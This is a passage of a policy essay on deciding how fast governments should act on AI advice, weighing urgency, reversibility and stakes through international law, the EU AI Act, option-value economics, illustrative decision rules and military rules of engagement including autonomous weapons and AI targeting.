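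Automation bias weakens human reviews too, so Ghanem wants reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the machine's answer. An agency should include the extra time this takes when it works out how long a competent review needs.

### Provisional measures at the International Court of Justice

Courts and lawmakers were deciding what urgency permits long before AI. The International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, often takes years to reach a judgment. Article 41 of its Statute lets it order provisional measures in the meantime to preserve either side's rights. Under its case law, the Court uses this power only if there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice to those rights before its final decision. It must also appear to have jurisdiction, and the rights claimed must be at least plausible.

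In effect, the International Court of Justice tests urgency by asking whether the harm could occur before it finishes its full review. In 1991 Finland asked it to stop Denmark from building a bridge over the Great Belt, a strait that tall drilling rigs from Finnish shipyards had to pass through. Denmark assured the Court that nothing would block the channel before the end of 1994. The Court expected to decide the case by then, so it found no urgency and refused Finland's request, even though the harm might have been serious and hard to undo.

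The case of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen on death row in Arizona, left the Court far less time. Germany applied on the evening of 2 March 1999, the day before his execution date. The next day, without a hearing, the Court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution until the final decision. Arizona could still have carried out the sentence later if the United States had won, but nobody could have reversed an execution. Arizona executed him on 3 March despite the order. In 2001 the Court held that its provisional orders are binding and that the United States had breached this one.

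### Urgent countermeasures between states

A state injured by a breach of international law may take countermeasures to make the other state comply. These are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation. Article 49(3) of the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) requires the injured state to choose, as far as possible, countermeasures that let it resume the suspended obligation later.

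The words "as far as possible" allow some exceptions. The International Law Commission, which wrote the articles, accepted that some effects cannot be reversed. For example, if a state suspends its duty to give notice of an activity and then carries the activity out, giving notice afterwards is useless. But the Commission thought that deliberately inflicting irreparable damage could amount to punishment, and countermeasures must not be used to punish.

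Article 52 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility normally requires an injured state to call on the other state to comply, notify it of planned countermeasures and offer to negotiate. Under Article 52(2), the injured state may skip the notice and the offer if it needs urgent countermeasures to preserve its rights, but it must still call for compliance. The Commission had in mind temporary measures, such as freezing bank accounts that the other state might otherwise empty.

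A state that takes countermeasures quickly must still suspend them once the wrongful act has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, unless the other state fails to take part in good faith. If the state that acted was wrong about the original breach, it is itself responsible for breaking the law. That liability gives a government a reason to check an AI system's report that another state has attacked its networks, even if it has no duty to warn that state first.

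These rules have less force than a treaty. The General Assembly took note of the articles and commended them to governments, as Tams (2002) records. In 1997 the International Court of Justice described reversibility as a condition for lawful countermeasures, but did not have to apply it because it had already found the countermeasure in that case disproportionate.

### Police face recognition in the EU

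The EU's AI Act applies urgency directly to AI. It generally bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, such as by comparing live camera images of a crowd with photographs of wanted people. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendments added new bans to Article 5 but left its rule on urgent police use unchanged.

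Police may use the technology to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes. They may do so only where national law allows it, and under Article 5(3) they normally need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. If the urgency is justified, they can start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results.

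The Act's preamble describes urgency as a situation in which police cannot, effectively and objectively, obtain permission first, because doing so would take longer than the time available. It also requires police to limit urgent use to the absolute minimum and to explain why they couldn't ask earlier, according to the European Commission's *Recital 35*. Even in urgent cases, police must already have assessed the system's effects on fundamental rights, though they can register it in the EU's database late.

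This arrangement has gaps. The police must make their request within 24 hours, but Article 5(3) sets no deadline for the judge's answer. Deleting the data also doesn't undo everything that happened in the meantime, such as officers stopping the wrong man in front of his employer. The Act reduces this risk by forbidding decisions based only on the system's output if they have adverse legal effects.

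The rule for recorded images is harder to explain by urgency. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) distinguishes live identification from searches of existing recordings. A recording will usually still be there after a judge has considered the request, so police have less need to search first. Yet when they are looking for a suspect or convicted person, Article 26(10) lets them seek authorisation up to 48 hours after the search, without having to show it was urgent. Lawmakers may have thought these searches less intrusive, which would be an argument about stakes. The EU has postponed this rule, along with other high-risk duties, until December 2027.

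Nobody can yet say much about how well the urgent procedure works. About a year after the bans in Article 5 took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action under them.

### Acting first and reviewing afterwards

These legal rules handle decisions that can't wait in the same sensible way. Officials or judges act provisionally, then submit the act to a full review soon afterwards. When that review is a request for permission, and refusal means stopping or undoing the act, the arrangement is called after-the-fact authorisation.

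How soon a decision must be reviewed depends on how long it stays reversible. Suppose a finance ministry freezes a company's bank account because an AI system has detected likely fraud. The company has enough cash elsewhere to pay staff and suppliers for five days. A judge who reviews the freeze within two days can lift a mistaken one with little lasting harm, but after two weeks the company may be bankrupt. Whether a limit of 24 or 48 hours is short enough therefore depends on how quickly harm builds up during the wait.

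The effect of a missed review also matters. Ghanem's example of a safe automatic action is blocking a suspicious internet source with a block that expires by itself. If the security team forgets about it, the source regains access. But if the ministry forgets about a freeze that continues until someone lifts it, the company remains subject to it. Expiry dates also help protect against emergency powers that outlast the emergency.

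A review afterwards is usually weaker than one beforehand, because the reviewer knows how things turned out. If police found a kidnapped child, few judges would want to rule that the search was unjustified, and if they found nobody, ruling against it may seem pointless. To judge fairly, the reviewer needs a record of what officials knew when they acted, including the AI system's recommendation and confidence level. An agency that acts first should create this record automatically, since people under pressure will not stop to write it.

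The approach fails when the action has no provisional version. Ghanem does not allow the AI system to take an action that cannot wait and falls outside the limits set in advance. This may be a tolerable rule in computer security. At the dam, if the engineer can't be reached and the system may not open the gates, they stay shut by default and the city may flood. Nobody can get a judge's permission afterwards for having left them closed. However, the dam's owner could have decided in dry weather at what water level the gates should open, who may give the order, and who may give it if that person is unavailable.

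## Stakes, and a rule that combines the three criteria

A decision's stakes are the size of the gain or loss, counting everyone affected. The dam's owner would be right to spend months deciding when the gates should open, because a city lies downstream. Spending months on a refund for unused train tickets would cost far more than the refund.

Stakes include the good that people miss out on. If a health ministry wrongly rejects a vaccine, the people the vaccine would have saved are part of the loss, even though nobody can name them. Money is an imperfect measure of stakes. A loss of 300 dollars may mean unpaid rent for one household and go unnoticed at a large company, so an agency that only adds up dollars will underrate the stakes of its decisions about poor people.

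### Small decisions in large numbers

An agency can measure stakes per case or in total. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI model to decide 10,000 claims a month, and a wrong refusal costs the claimant 300 dollars. If the model wrongly refuses 2 percent of claims, claimants together lose 60,000 dollars a month.

The total also depends on whether the errors are linked. If a hundred caseworkers decided the claims and made mistakes independently at the same 2 percent rate, there would nearly always be between about 160 and 240 errors. If the model instead usually made no mistakes, but had a 2 percent chance each month of a flaw that made it refuse every claim, the average loss would still be 60,000 dollars a month. But a bad month would bring 10,000 errors and cost 3 million dollars. Most real flaws fall between these extremes and affect one group, such as everyone with two part-time jobs.

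The bad month is also worse than fifty ordinary months combined, although the number of errors is the same. If staff can correct 40 errors a day, they need a week to correct 200 but about a year to correct 10,000. By then some claimants will have lost their homes, and the loss per person will be much more than 300 dollars. Each error is therefore harder to undo when one model repeats it thousands of times.

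A model that will make many decisions is also worth reviewing more carefully. A 30,000-dollar review would not be worthwhile for a single 60-dollar refund. But if a tax office plans to use a model on 100,000 such refunds, and a review would prevent errors in 1 percent of them, the review saves 60,000 dollars. The office can review the model once and then let it act quickly, as the aid agencies did with the flood forecast on the Benue.

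### Checks that fail together

Ghanem's warning that one AI model may miss another's errors draws on a result that Eckhardt and Lee proved about software. Suppose one model errs in 10 percent of cases and a checker would miss 10 percent of errors planted evenly across all cases. If the two fail independently, 1 percent of cases slip through. But some cases are hard for everyone. If all the trouble lies in the hardest fifth of cases, where the first model errs half the time and the checker misses half of its errors, the averages are still 10 percent each, but 5 percent of cases slip through. In general:

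share that slips through = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance measures how far the two models struggle with the same cases. Here it adds 4 percentage points.

People working independently can also make the same mistakes. Ghanem cites an experiment in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. AI models may be even more alike because many of them learn from the same material. He also cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models, which found that the models made broadly the same coding errors. Research by Goel and colleagues, which he also cites, suggests that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If that holds for government work, ten ministries could buy from ten companies and still share a flaw. Most of the evidence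 comes from software, though, so an agency would have to test this on its own cases.

### The value of waiting for information

An agency that waits may learn something that changes its decision, and economists have worked out how much this is worth when the decision is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict an activity somewhat if it may do permanent damage. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Analysts often replace an uncertain benefit with its average, and Henry showed that this leads governments to make irreversible decisions more often than they should, even if they are indifferent to risk.

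*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the simplest version of the argument. As with the redwood forest, a government can develop a piece of land now or in a second period, but it can't reverse the development. It doesn't yet know how much the land will be worth developed or undeveloped, but it will find out before the second period begins.

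Suppose houses on the land would be worth 120 million dollars in the second period. A forest would be worth 200 million if it turns out to protect the local water supply and 20 million if it doesn't, with equal odds. The forest's average value is 110 million, so a planner who goes by averages builds the houses. A government that waits to find out can keep the forest if it protects the water supply and build the houses if it doesn't. That gives it 160 million on average, 40 million more than the planner gets.

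Economists call the 40 million the quasi-option value. Writing E for the average over possible outcomes, it is:

E[max(forest, houses)] − max(E[forest], E[houses])

The value of the information gained by waiting can never be negative, because a government that has waited can still make the choice it would have made at the start. However, waiting also means losing the benefits of building now. If building now adds 25 million dollars in benefits in the first period, the government still gains 15 million by waiting. If it adds 50 million, the government should build. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the same condition for business investment: a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

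As OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out, delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty in the meantime. The value of waiting to learn more also varies widely. OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvement.

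Economists disagree about whether this is the same as the option value investors use. Fisher argues that it is. A reply, *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, argues that the investors' version also includes a gain from waiting that doesn't depend on uncertainty. For example, a ministry may be right to delay buying computers because the price is falling, but that gives officials no reason to use the delay to review an AI system's advice on which computers to buy.

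*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the general result holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one year for consumption in another.

### A rule for fast and slow decisions

A similar comparison gives a rule for choosing between fast adoption and slow deliberation. The rule is an illustration with invented numbers and doesn't come from any of these economists.

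Suppose that the AI system's advice is right with probability *p*, and that people who deliberate are right with probability *q*. A right choice gains *G* and a wrong one costs *K*. Deliberating also costs *D*, the harm done by the delay. On average the two approaches are worth:

fast adoption = *pG* − (1 − *p*)*K*

slow deliberation = *qG* − (1 − *q*)*K* − *D*

Fast adoption is therefore better when:

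*D* > (*q* − *p*)(*G* + *K*)

On the right-hand side, *q* − *p* is how much more often deliberation gets the answer right, and *G* + *K* is the difference in value between a right answer and a wrong one. Together they give the value of the information that deliberation provides, so the rule resembles Bernanke's condition. Reversibility lowers *K*, and urgency raises *D*, which may be close to zero for most of the decision window and then climb steeply at the end.

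Suppose the AI advice is right 80 percent of the time and deliberation 95 percent, a right choice gains 10, and a wrong one causes an irreversible loss of 90. The threshold is then 0.15 × 100, or 15, so the government should deliberate unless the delay causes a larger loss. If staff can undo every error, leaving a loss of only 5, the threshold drops to 2.25. If they catch only half the errors in time, the average loss per error is 47.5 and the threshold is about 8.6.

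| Errors that staff undo | Cost of an error | Delay cost above which fast adoption beats deliberation | Value of fast adoption | Value of deliberation before subtracting the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 2.25 | 7 | 9.25 |
| Half | 47.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 7.1 |
| None | 90 | 15 | −10 | 5 |

An agency that overestimates its ability to catch errors will act too fast. If it assumes it catches every error but catches only half, and the loss from a delay is 5, it will adopt the advice at once when it should deliberate.

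The threshold can be lower still if staff can undo an error and then make the right choice. For example, an office that wrongly refuses a grant may be able to correct the error and pay it a week later. The only loss is the 5 it spends on the correction, so the threshold is 0.15 × 5 = 0.75.

High stakes alone do not favour deliberation. If the gain, the loss and the harm from delay all become a thousand times larger, both sides of the inequality grow equally and the answer stays the same. The stakes are high in both war and flood relief, but compared with a mistake, delay usually does little harm in war and a great deal in flood relief. Higher stakes do justify more effort in estimating the numbers, since a wrong estimate does more harm.

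### When deliberation is no more accurate

If *q* equals *p*, the threshold is zero, and any harm from delay favours fast adoption. If *q* is lower, the threshold is negative. With *q* at 0.7, *p* at 0.8 and an irreversible loss of 90, the threshold is −10, so people would need to gain at least 10 from the delay for deliberation to be worthwhile. A permanent loss then strengthens the case for fast adoption, because the slower method makes more irreversible mistakes.

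People who deliberate can see the AI system's advice, so *q* shouldn't normally be lower than *p*. It will be lower if they often overrule good advice, or if they are too tired or hurried to recognise it. Anyone who accepts the rule has to accept that it could favour adopting irreversible decisions quickly, though whether AI systems will come to judge better than people is a separate question.

An average may also be the wrong way to judge a catastrophe. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought that people should give disproportionate weight to the worst outcomes when consequences are irreversible. In the example, a government that agrees could count a loss of 90 as 300, which would raise the threshold from 15 to 46.5. The choice of weight is a moral judgment, and officials should make it before they see which answer it produces.

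### Doing nothing

A government can also leave the default in place. With the original numbers, adopting the irreversible measure at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90, or −10. If the default is worth 0, the government shouldn't adopt the measure at once, however much harm a delay would do.

Fast adoption can be better than deliberation and still be worse than doing nothing. Suppose that delay causes a loss of 20, which leaves deliberation worth −15, and that fast adoption is worth −10. Fast adoption then passes a test that compares only the two, but the government would do better to leave things alone, which is worth 0. Deliberation is better than doing nothing only if the loss from delay is less than 5.

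When doing nothing is worth 0, fast adoption is better than the default only if *p* is greater than *K* ÷ (*G* + *K*). Advice on the irreversible measure would have to be right more than 90 percent of the time. If staff could undo any error at a loss of 5, the advice would have to be right only a little over a third of the time.

A government has to estimate the value of doing nothing, just as it would for any other choice. It should also look for cheap ways to keep other choices available. Sunstein compares such precautions to buying a financial option, such as the right to buy a share at 50 dollars in six months. The buyer pays a small sum now and may never use the right, but can learn more before deciding.

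### Four combinations of urgency and reversibility

Urgency and reversibility give four combinations, which suit different ways of using AI advice.

| | Officials can easily undo an error | An error is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Little time | Closing a bridge after an AI model detects a crack: act at once, then inspect | Opening the gates of a failing dam: follow a plan made in advance, or compare the likely losses |
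| Plenty of time | Changing the timing of traffic lights: try it in one district and measure the result | Choosing a burial site for nuclear waste: deliberate |

If the model is wrong about the crack, engineers can reopen the bridge the next morning, and drivers have lost some time. If it is right, waiting for the engineers could kill people. The bridge would belong in a different cell if it were the only route to a hospital, because a mistaken closure could then kill someone in an ambulance.

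The traffic lights aren't urgent, but the city would probably learn more from a month's trial of the new timings in one district than from a year of debate, and it can restore the old timings if queues get longer. Learning by acting makes sense when mistakes do little harm. A trial is of limited use at the waste site because a leak may not appear for centuries. An extra year of study there does little harm if the waste is safe where it is, but more if the present containers are corroding.

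The dam example shows what to do when a decision is both urgent and irreversible. Suppose opening the gates would kill 60 people in the village but prevent a dam failure that would kill 400 in the city. If the AI model's warning has an 80 percent chance of being right, leaving the gates shut would kill 320 people on average. Opening them at once would kill 60, so the default of leaving them shut is by far the worst choice.

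A perfect check that finished in time would reduce the average loss to 48 lives, 12 fewer than opening the gates at once, because the engineer would open them only if the dam was going to fail. But if the check overran, the average loss would be 320. The check is therefore worth starting only if the chance of overrunning is below about 4 percent. Her full review would take 40 of the 45 minutes available, so the risk is probably higher than that. She might still have time for a ten-minute look at the gauges.

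With these numbers, urgency takes priority. If the village had 300 residents, though, a perfect check would save 60 lives on average and would be worth starting even with a 70 percent chance of overrunning. Neither criterion takes priority in general, so the engineer needs at least rough numbers to choose between them.

### Ambiguity, verifiability and manipulation

MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, which draws on interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, sorts decisions by different criteria, ambiguity and risk. A decision is ambiguous if the data allow several reasonable answers. Under its scheme, companies automate decisions when both are low and leave people in charge when both are high. For example, at One NZ, a telecommunications company, AI agents recommend how to manage power use across the network, but people decide because the choice involves trading reliability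 against cost.

MIT CISR's risk category combines how bad an error would be with how hard it would be to reverse, which makes the scheme simple but hides the difference between a large temporary loss and a smaller permanent one. The scheme also has no separate criterion for urgency, which a government facing a flood needs, though a company choosing how to run a marketing campaign may not.

Ghanem's five criteria are closer to the proposal. He uses consequence, reversibility and time, and adds verifiability and exposure to manipulation. Verifiability means that an independent check exists, ideally one that doesn't rely on another AI model. He allows full autonomy only if an action can be undone automatically and quickly, the harm from an error is low, a good independent check exists, and adversaries have little influence over the inputs. When verification is poor and either the potential harm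 or the exposure to manipulation is high, the system may only advise.

These additions affect numbers that the rule treats as given. If an agency can't verify a model's answers, it doesn't know *p*. Suppose *p* could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.95. If deliberation is right 95 percent of the time and an irreversible loss is 90, the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 25, so the rule gives little guidance.

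Manipulation makes *p* lower in use than it was in testing. For example, a model might judge 95 percent of ordinary grant applications correctly. If fraudsters learn which answers it accepts and submit a fifth of all applications, and the model judges only 10 percent of theirs correctly, its overall accuracy falls to 78 percent. An agency that still used the 95 percent figure from its tests would act too fast, and the fraudsters would benefit.

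*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a scheme for project teams, considers how well an AI system has performed on the specific type of task. An unproven system starts at the lowest level of autonomy, or is kept off the task if an error would be grave. Bara recommends at least three cycles of work without a critical error before the first promotion, and more before later ones. Any team member can demote the system at once if its results are bad enough. Bara has not tested the scheme in the field, and the thresholds are only estimates, but it makes sense to require more evidence for granting autonomy than for taking it away. A government could use a system's record on each kind of decision to estimate *p*.

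### Disagreement, fairness and responsibility

Some decisions have no agreed right answer, so *p* and *q* have no clear meaning. Li uses the organisational theorist Karl Weick's distinction between uncertainty, where people lack information, and equivocality, where they interpret the same information differently. Suppose a council is deciding whether to close a village school. People may agree that the school has 19 pupils and costs twice the average per child, but still disagree about whether its purpose is to teach children cheaply or to keep the village alive. A more accurate forecast won't settle that disagreement.

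Li thinks AI can help when information is missing but not when interpretations conflict. This goes too far, since an AI model might help the council by setting out each side's case or finding a compromise nobody had considered. Li also expects these limits to remain however much the models improve, but bases this on social theory, not tests. Li is convincing on the more modest point that the council still has to choose between the two purposes and defend its choice to the villagers, however good the model's suggestion is.

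Urgency, reversibility and total stakes also leave out how errors are distributed across groups. Two models may both be right 80 percent of the time, and their errors may do the same total harm, while one spreads its mistakes evenly and the other makes nearly all of them about immigrants. The rule gives the same result for both. A government that cares about equal treatment has to check error rates for each group separately, and may have to reject a model that passes every other test.

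Another omission is responsibility. Li argues that some tasks need a particular person to answer for the result, even if a computer could do them easily. A prisoner can appeal against a judge's sentence, for example, and the public can ask the judge for reasons. That is valuable even when a machine would have chosen the same number of years. At the dam, counting lives favours opening the gates, but it doesn't establish who had the right to put the village at risk. The dam's owner could have asked the villagers and the city's residents that question before the storm, when there was time to hear their answers.

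## Rules of engagement

Armed forces try to settle hard questions before a crisis, because a captain whose ship is under attack may have no time to consult anyone. They do this through rules of engagement, orders that state when and against whom troops may use force and whose approval they need. According to the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a reference book for US military lawyers, the rules carry national policy to commanders in the field, particularly when those commanders may be unable to reach higher authority.

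Rules of engagement sort decisions much as tests of urgency, reversibility and stakes would, though nobody designed them around those tests. Troops decide on the spot whether to fire in self-defence. Planned strikes go through more checks and may need a senior officer's approval, and political leaders keep some decisions for themselves.

### Self-defence

The US Standing Rules of Engagement date from 2005. The Department of Defense (2023) released a partly censored copy in response to a public-records request. The military may have revised the rules since 2005, although the 2020 handbook still cites them.

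Under these rules, a unit's commander always has the right and the duty to defend it against a hostile act (an attack or other use of force) or demonstrated hostile intent (a threat of imminent force). Troops at any level may judge whether force is imminent, and the commander needs no permission to respond.

This is a looser test of urgency than comparing the decision window with the time a review needs. Under the rules, imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", so a captain might fire while he still had time to find out more. But under other provisions, forces should warn the other side and let it withdraw if time permits, and they may use only as much force as the defence requires, and only while the threat continues.

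The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) offers model rules that any country can adapt. Under these rules, hostile intent requires both the capability and the intention to attack. Signs include aiming a weapon or closing to within range. The handbook also suggests ways to learn more before attacking, such as sending a radio query, firing a warning shot, or changing course to see whether an approaching aircraft follows. These take little time and may prevent an irreversible mistake. The handbook also lists a failure to respond as a possible sign of hostile intent, but that failure is weak evidence if the other side never received the message.

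### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

The captain, Will Rogers, had reason to fear waiting too long. In May 1987 another American ship in the Gulf, the USS Stark, had held its fire as an Iraqi jet approached, and the jet's missiles killed 37 of the crew.

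The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. His crew had identified the aircraft as an F-14 fighter and told him it was descending towards the ship, when it was climbing. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the altitude correctly. The inquiry thought stress had played a large part, and that the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. The crew had also sent most of their warnings on a military frequency the airliner couldn't receive.

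The inquiry concluded that Rogers had acted prudently, given what his crew had told him and how little time he had. The urgency excused his quick decision, but the deaths were irreversible. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families of the Iranian victims $61.8 million, with $300,000 for each wage earner killed and $150,000 for each other victim.

The machine had the right altitude and the people misread it, so this failure did not come from trusting a machine too much. An automatic alert that the aircraft was climbing might have saved the passengers. Rogers may have had so little time partly because of where his ship was. Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US officer in 1988, acknowledged four years later that the Vincennes was inside Iranian waters when it fired. It had crossed into them during the fight with the gunboats.

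The standing rules tell crews to consider how hard an aircraft is to identify before they fire, but their published definition of hostile intent doesn't specify how likely an attack must be. Suppose a captain thinks an aircraft is either a fighter whose attack would kill 37 sailors, the number killed on the Stark, or an airliner carrying 290 people. If he counts every life equally and leaves out the fighter's crew, firing saves lives on average only if the chance of an attack exceeds about 89 percent. If an attack would kill 200 sailors, the figure falls to about 59 percent. A captain with a duty to defend his ship will probably fire when the chance is lower than either figure.

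### Planned strikes

A planned strike is usually less urgent than self-defence, especially if the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow. The Sanremo handbook's checklist for such attacks has eleven steps. Planners first ask whether their orders allow the attack, whether the target is on a no-strike list, whether it contributes to the enemy's military action, and whether destroying it offers a definite advantage.

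Planners who expect an attack to harm civilians must answer five further questions: whether their orders permit such harm, whether another target would give the same advantage at less risk, whether they have taken all feasible precautions, whether they have warned civilians where circumstances allow, and whether the expected harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. If the harm is excessive, they must call off the attack. If the attack passes all five tests, they may proceed, but they have to keep watching and reconsider if circumstances change.

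A commander can set stricter limits than the law does. For example, he can ban attacks that planners expect to kill more than a certain number of civilians, or order troops to disable a target instead of destroying it. An order to disable makes a strike more reversible, because engineers may be able to restore a power station within weeks if troops only cut its lines.

Some armed forces also require more senior approval as the expected harm rises. The New York Times reported that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any airstrike they thought likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed over 50 such strikes, and he approved them all. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether commanders proposed only strikes they could justify or whether the approval was a formality.

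A threshold based on expected civilian deaths can fail if the estimate is wrong. If planners believe that a building holds only soldiers, they expect no civilian deaths, and the strike needs no special approval. On the Sanremo checklist, planners who expect no harm to civilians skip from the fifth step to the eleventh, missing all the questions about protecting them. One wrong database entry can therefore send a very harmful strike through the quickest route.

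### Decisions reserved for leaders

Under the standing rules, only the president or the defense secretary may authorise US forces to defend another country's troops or civilians, which the rules call collective self-defence. Within the Pentagon, only the secretary may approve operations to intercept ships at sea. An interception may be reversible, since a navy can release a ship it has stopped, but it may also interfere with freedom of navigation and provoke a response from the ship's home country. A captain is badly placed to judge these political stakes.

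A leader's deliberation over who the enemy is can also make many later decisions by troops faster. Once the appropriate authority has declared an enemy force hostile, US troops may attack its members without waiting for a hostile act. They must still judge whether the person in front of them belongs to that force, and they can get that wrong.

Rules of engagement need a default for situations their drafters didn't foresee. The US standing rules are permissive, so commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless someone has restricted it. Cole and colleagues instead tell commanders to assume that, beyond self-defence, they have no authority for an action the rules don't mention. The Pentagon uses a stricter default for operations on US territory, where weapons and tactics that its rules don't approve need the secretary's permission. The restrictive default seems safer for an AI system,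 because its judgment is least tested in situations its designers didn't foresee.

It also matters which rules troops think they are applying. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) criticises the standing rules for using a single standard whenever troops target people because of their conduct. It argues that this has led many soldiers to wrongly believe that self-defence is the legal basis for using force in war. In the Sanremo handbook, a commander's extra limits on civilian harm don't generally apply to self-defence, so troops who describe a planned attack as self-defence could avoid those limits.

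### The exception for urgent defence in Directive 3000.09

Some attacks arrive too quickly for a person to approve each response. Suppose 40 drones will reach a ship within two minutes, and an operator needs 15 seconds to check each one. The checks would take ten minutes, so the ratio of time available to time needed is 0.2.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before troops receive it. The directive waives this review for supervised systems that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack uses so many missiles or drones at once that the defenders can't deal with them one by one.

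Under the exception, an operator must supervise the system, which puts a human on the loop. The system may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people. This restriction protects people less if the system mistakes a crewed aircraft for a missile, as a Patriot battery did with the British Tornado in 2003. The weapon must still pass realistic tests and allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and officials must document why they think the exception applies.

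The exception is slightly odd as an application of the urgency test. A missile crew may have seconds to act, but the officials who approve the weapon's development usually have months. A weapon's speed in use is a reason to examine it more carefully beforehand, since nobody will have time to correct it in battle. A better defence of the exception is that navies and air-defence units have used such systems for decades and know them fairly well. That argument weakens when a new AI model replaces the familiar software.

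The directive may change soon. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. The deadline passed in September, and apparently there was no public report of a new text by early October, so the 2023 wording is the latest that outsiders can assess.

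Human Rights Watch (2023) said the current directive does not adequately address the ethical and legal risks of autonomous weapons. Just Security wants the update to include clearer definitions, since the standard of "appropriate" judgment has no agreed meaning. The Pentagon's leaders are more concerned with speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September and complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

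### AI targeting in the 2026 Iran war

US forces used AI widely in the war with Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, confirmed that they used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to process data, Arab News reported in September. He said work that had taken hours or days now took seconds, which let commanders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

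Both claims could be true if the time saved came from gathering and sorting information. But a promise that humans decide does not specify how long they take or what they check.

Military doctrine may be moving away from human approval. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an April 2026 revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg reviewed. The doctrine envisages moving from systems in which a person initiates each action to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets on its own. The doctrine's new chapter doesn't contradict this description of current practice, because the chapter concerns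 the future.

The worst known error of the war was a US strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Arab News reports that at least 168 people died, most of them children, while Bloomberg reports an estimate of 120 children killed. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The Pentagon announced an investigation.

No one has established that AI contributed to this strike. Arab News reported in September that the United States had not disclosed whether its forces used AI in the strike. Cooper confirmed that they used AI in the campaign, so they may have used it here, but that doesn't show that an AI system chose the school, ranked it as a target or missed a sign that children were there. His assurance about final decisions also doesn't rule out that an AI recommendation misled the person who decided.

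The remedy depends on the cause. If officers had the right information but rushed, they needed more time. If their records wrongly listed the school as part of the base, a slow review of the same records might have led to the same strike, so they needed an independent source. Several targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg that software could compare planned targets with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. That would be a good use of AI's speed, because the check would be quick enough to do every time.

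### Judgment in advance

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that asking a person to approve each strike is the wrong safeguard because the request comes too late. By the time an officer sees a proposed target, algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked the options, leaving the officer little to choose from. If people had to approve every earlier step as well, most of the speed would be lost. Annett and Giordano would therefore build the commander's intentions into the software beforehand, so that human choices limit every automated step.

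Final approval is a weak form of control on its own. If a system discards 990 possible targets and shows an officer ten, he can reject all ten, but he can't see whether any of the 990 was better. People can also usefully exercise judgment in advance, as they do when they set rules of engagement. When a government declares a force hostile or bans attacks on a list of sites, it shapes thousands of later decisions that it could never review one by one.

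However, these rules work partly because a person applies them. Cole and colleagues warn that no checklist of indicators can conclusively establish hostile intent, and they rely on troops' best judgment. Software that carries out a commander's intentions without asking anyone needs either the checklist they think impossible or a model whose judgment commanders trust. A commander who finds a rule unclear must also ask for clarification at once. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires a weapon to stop or request more operator input if it cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its operators intended.

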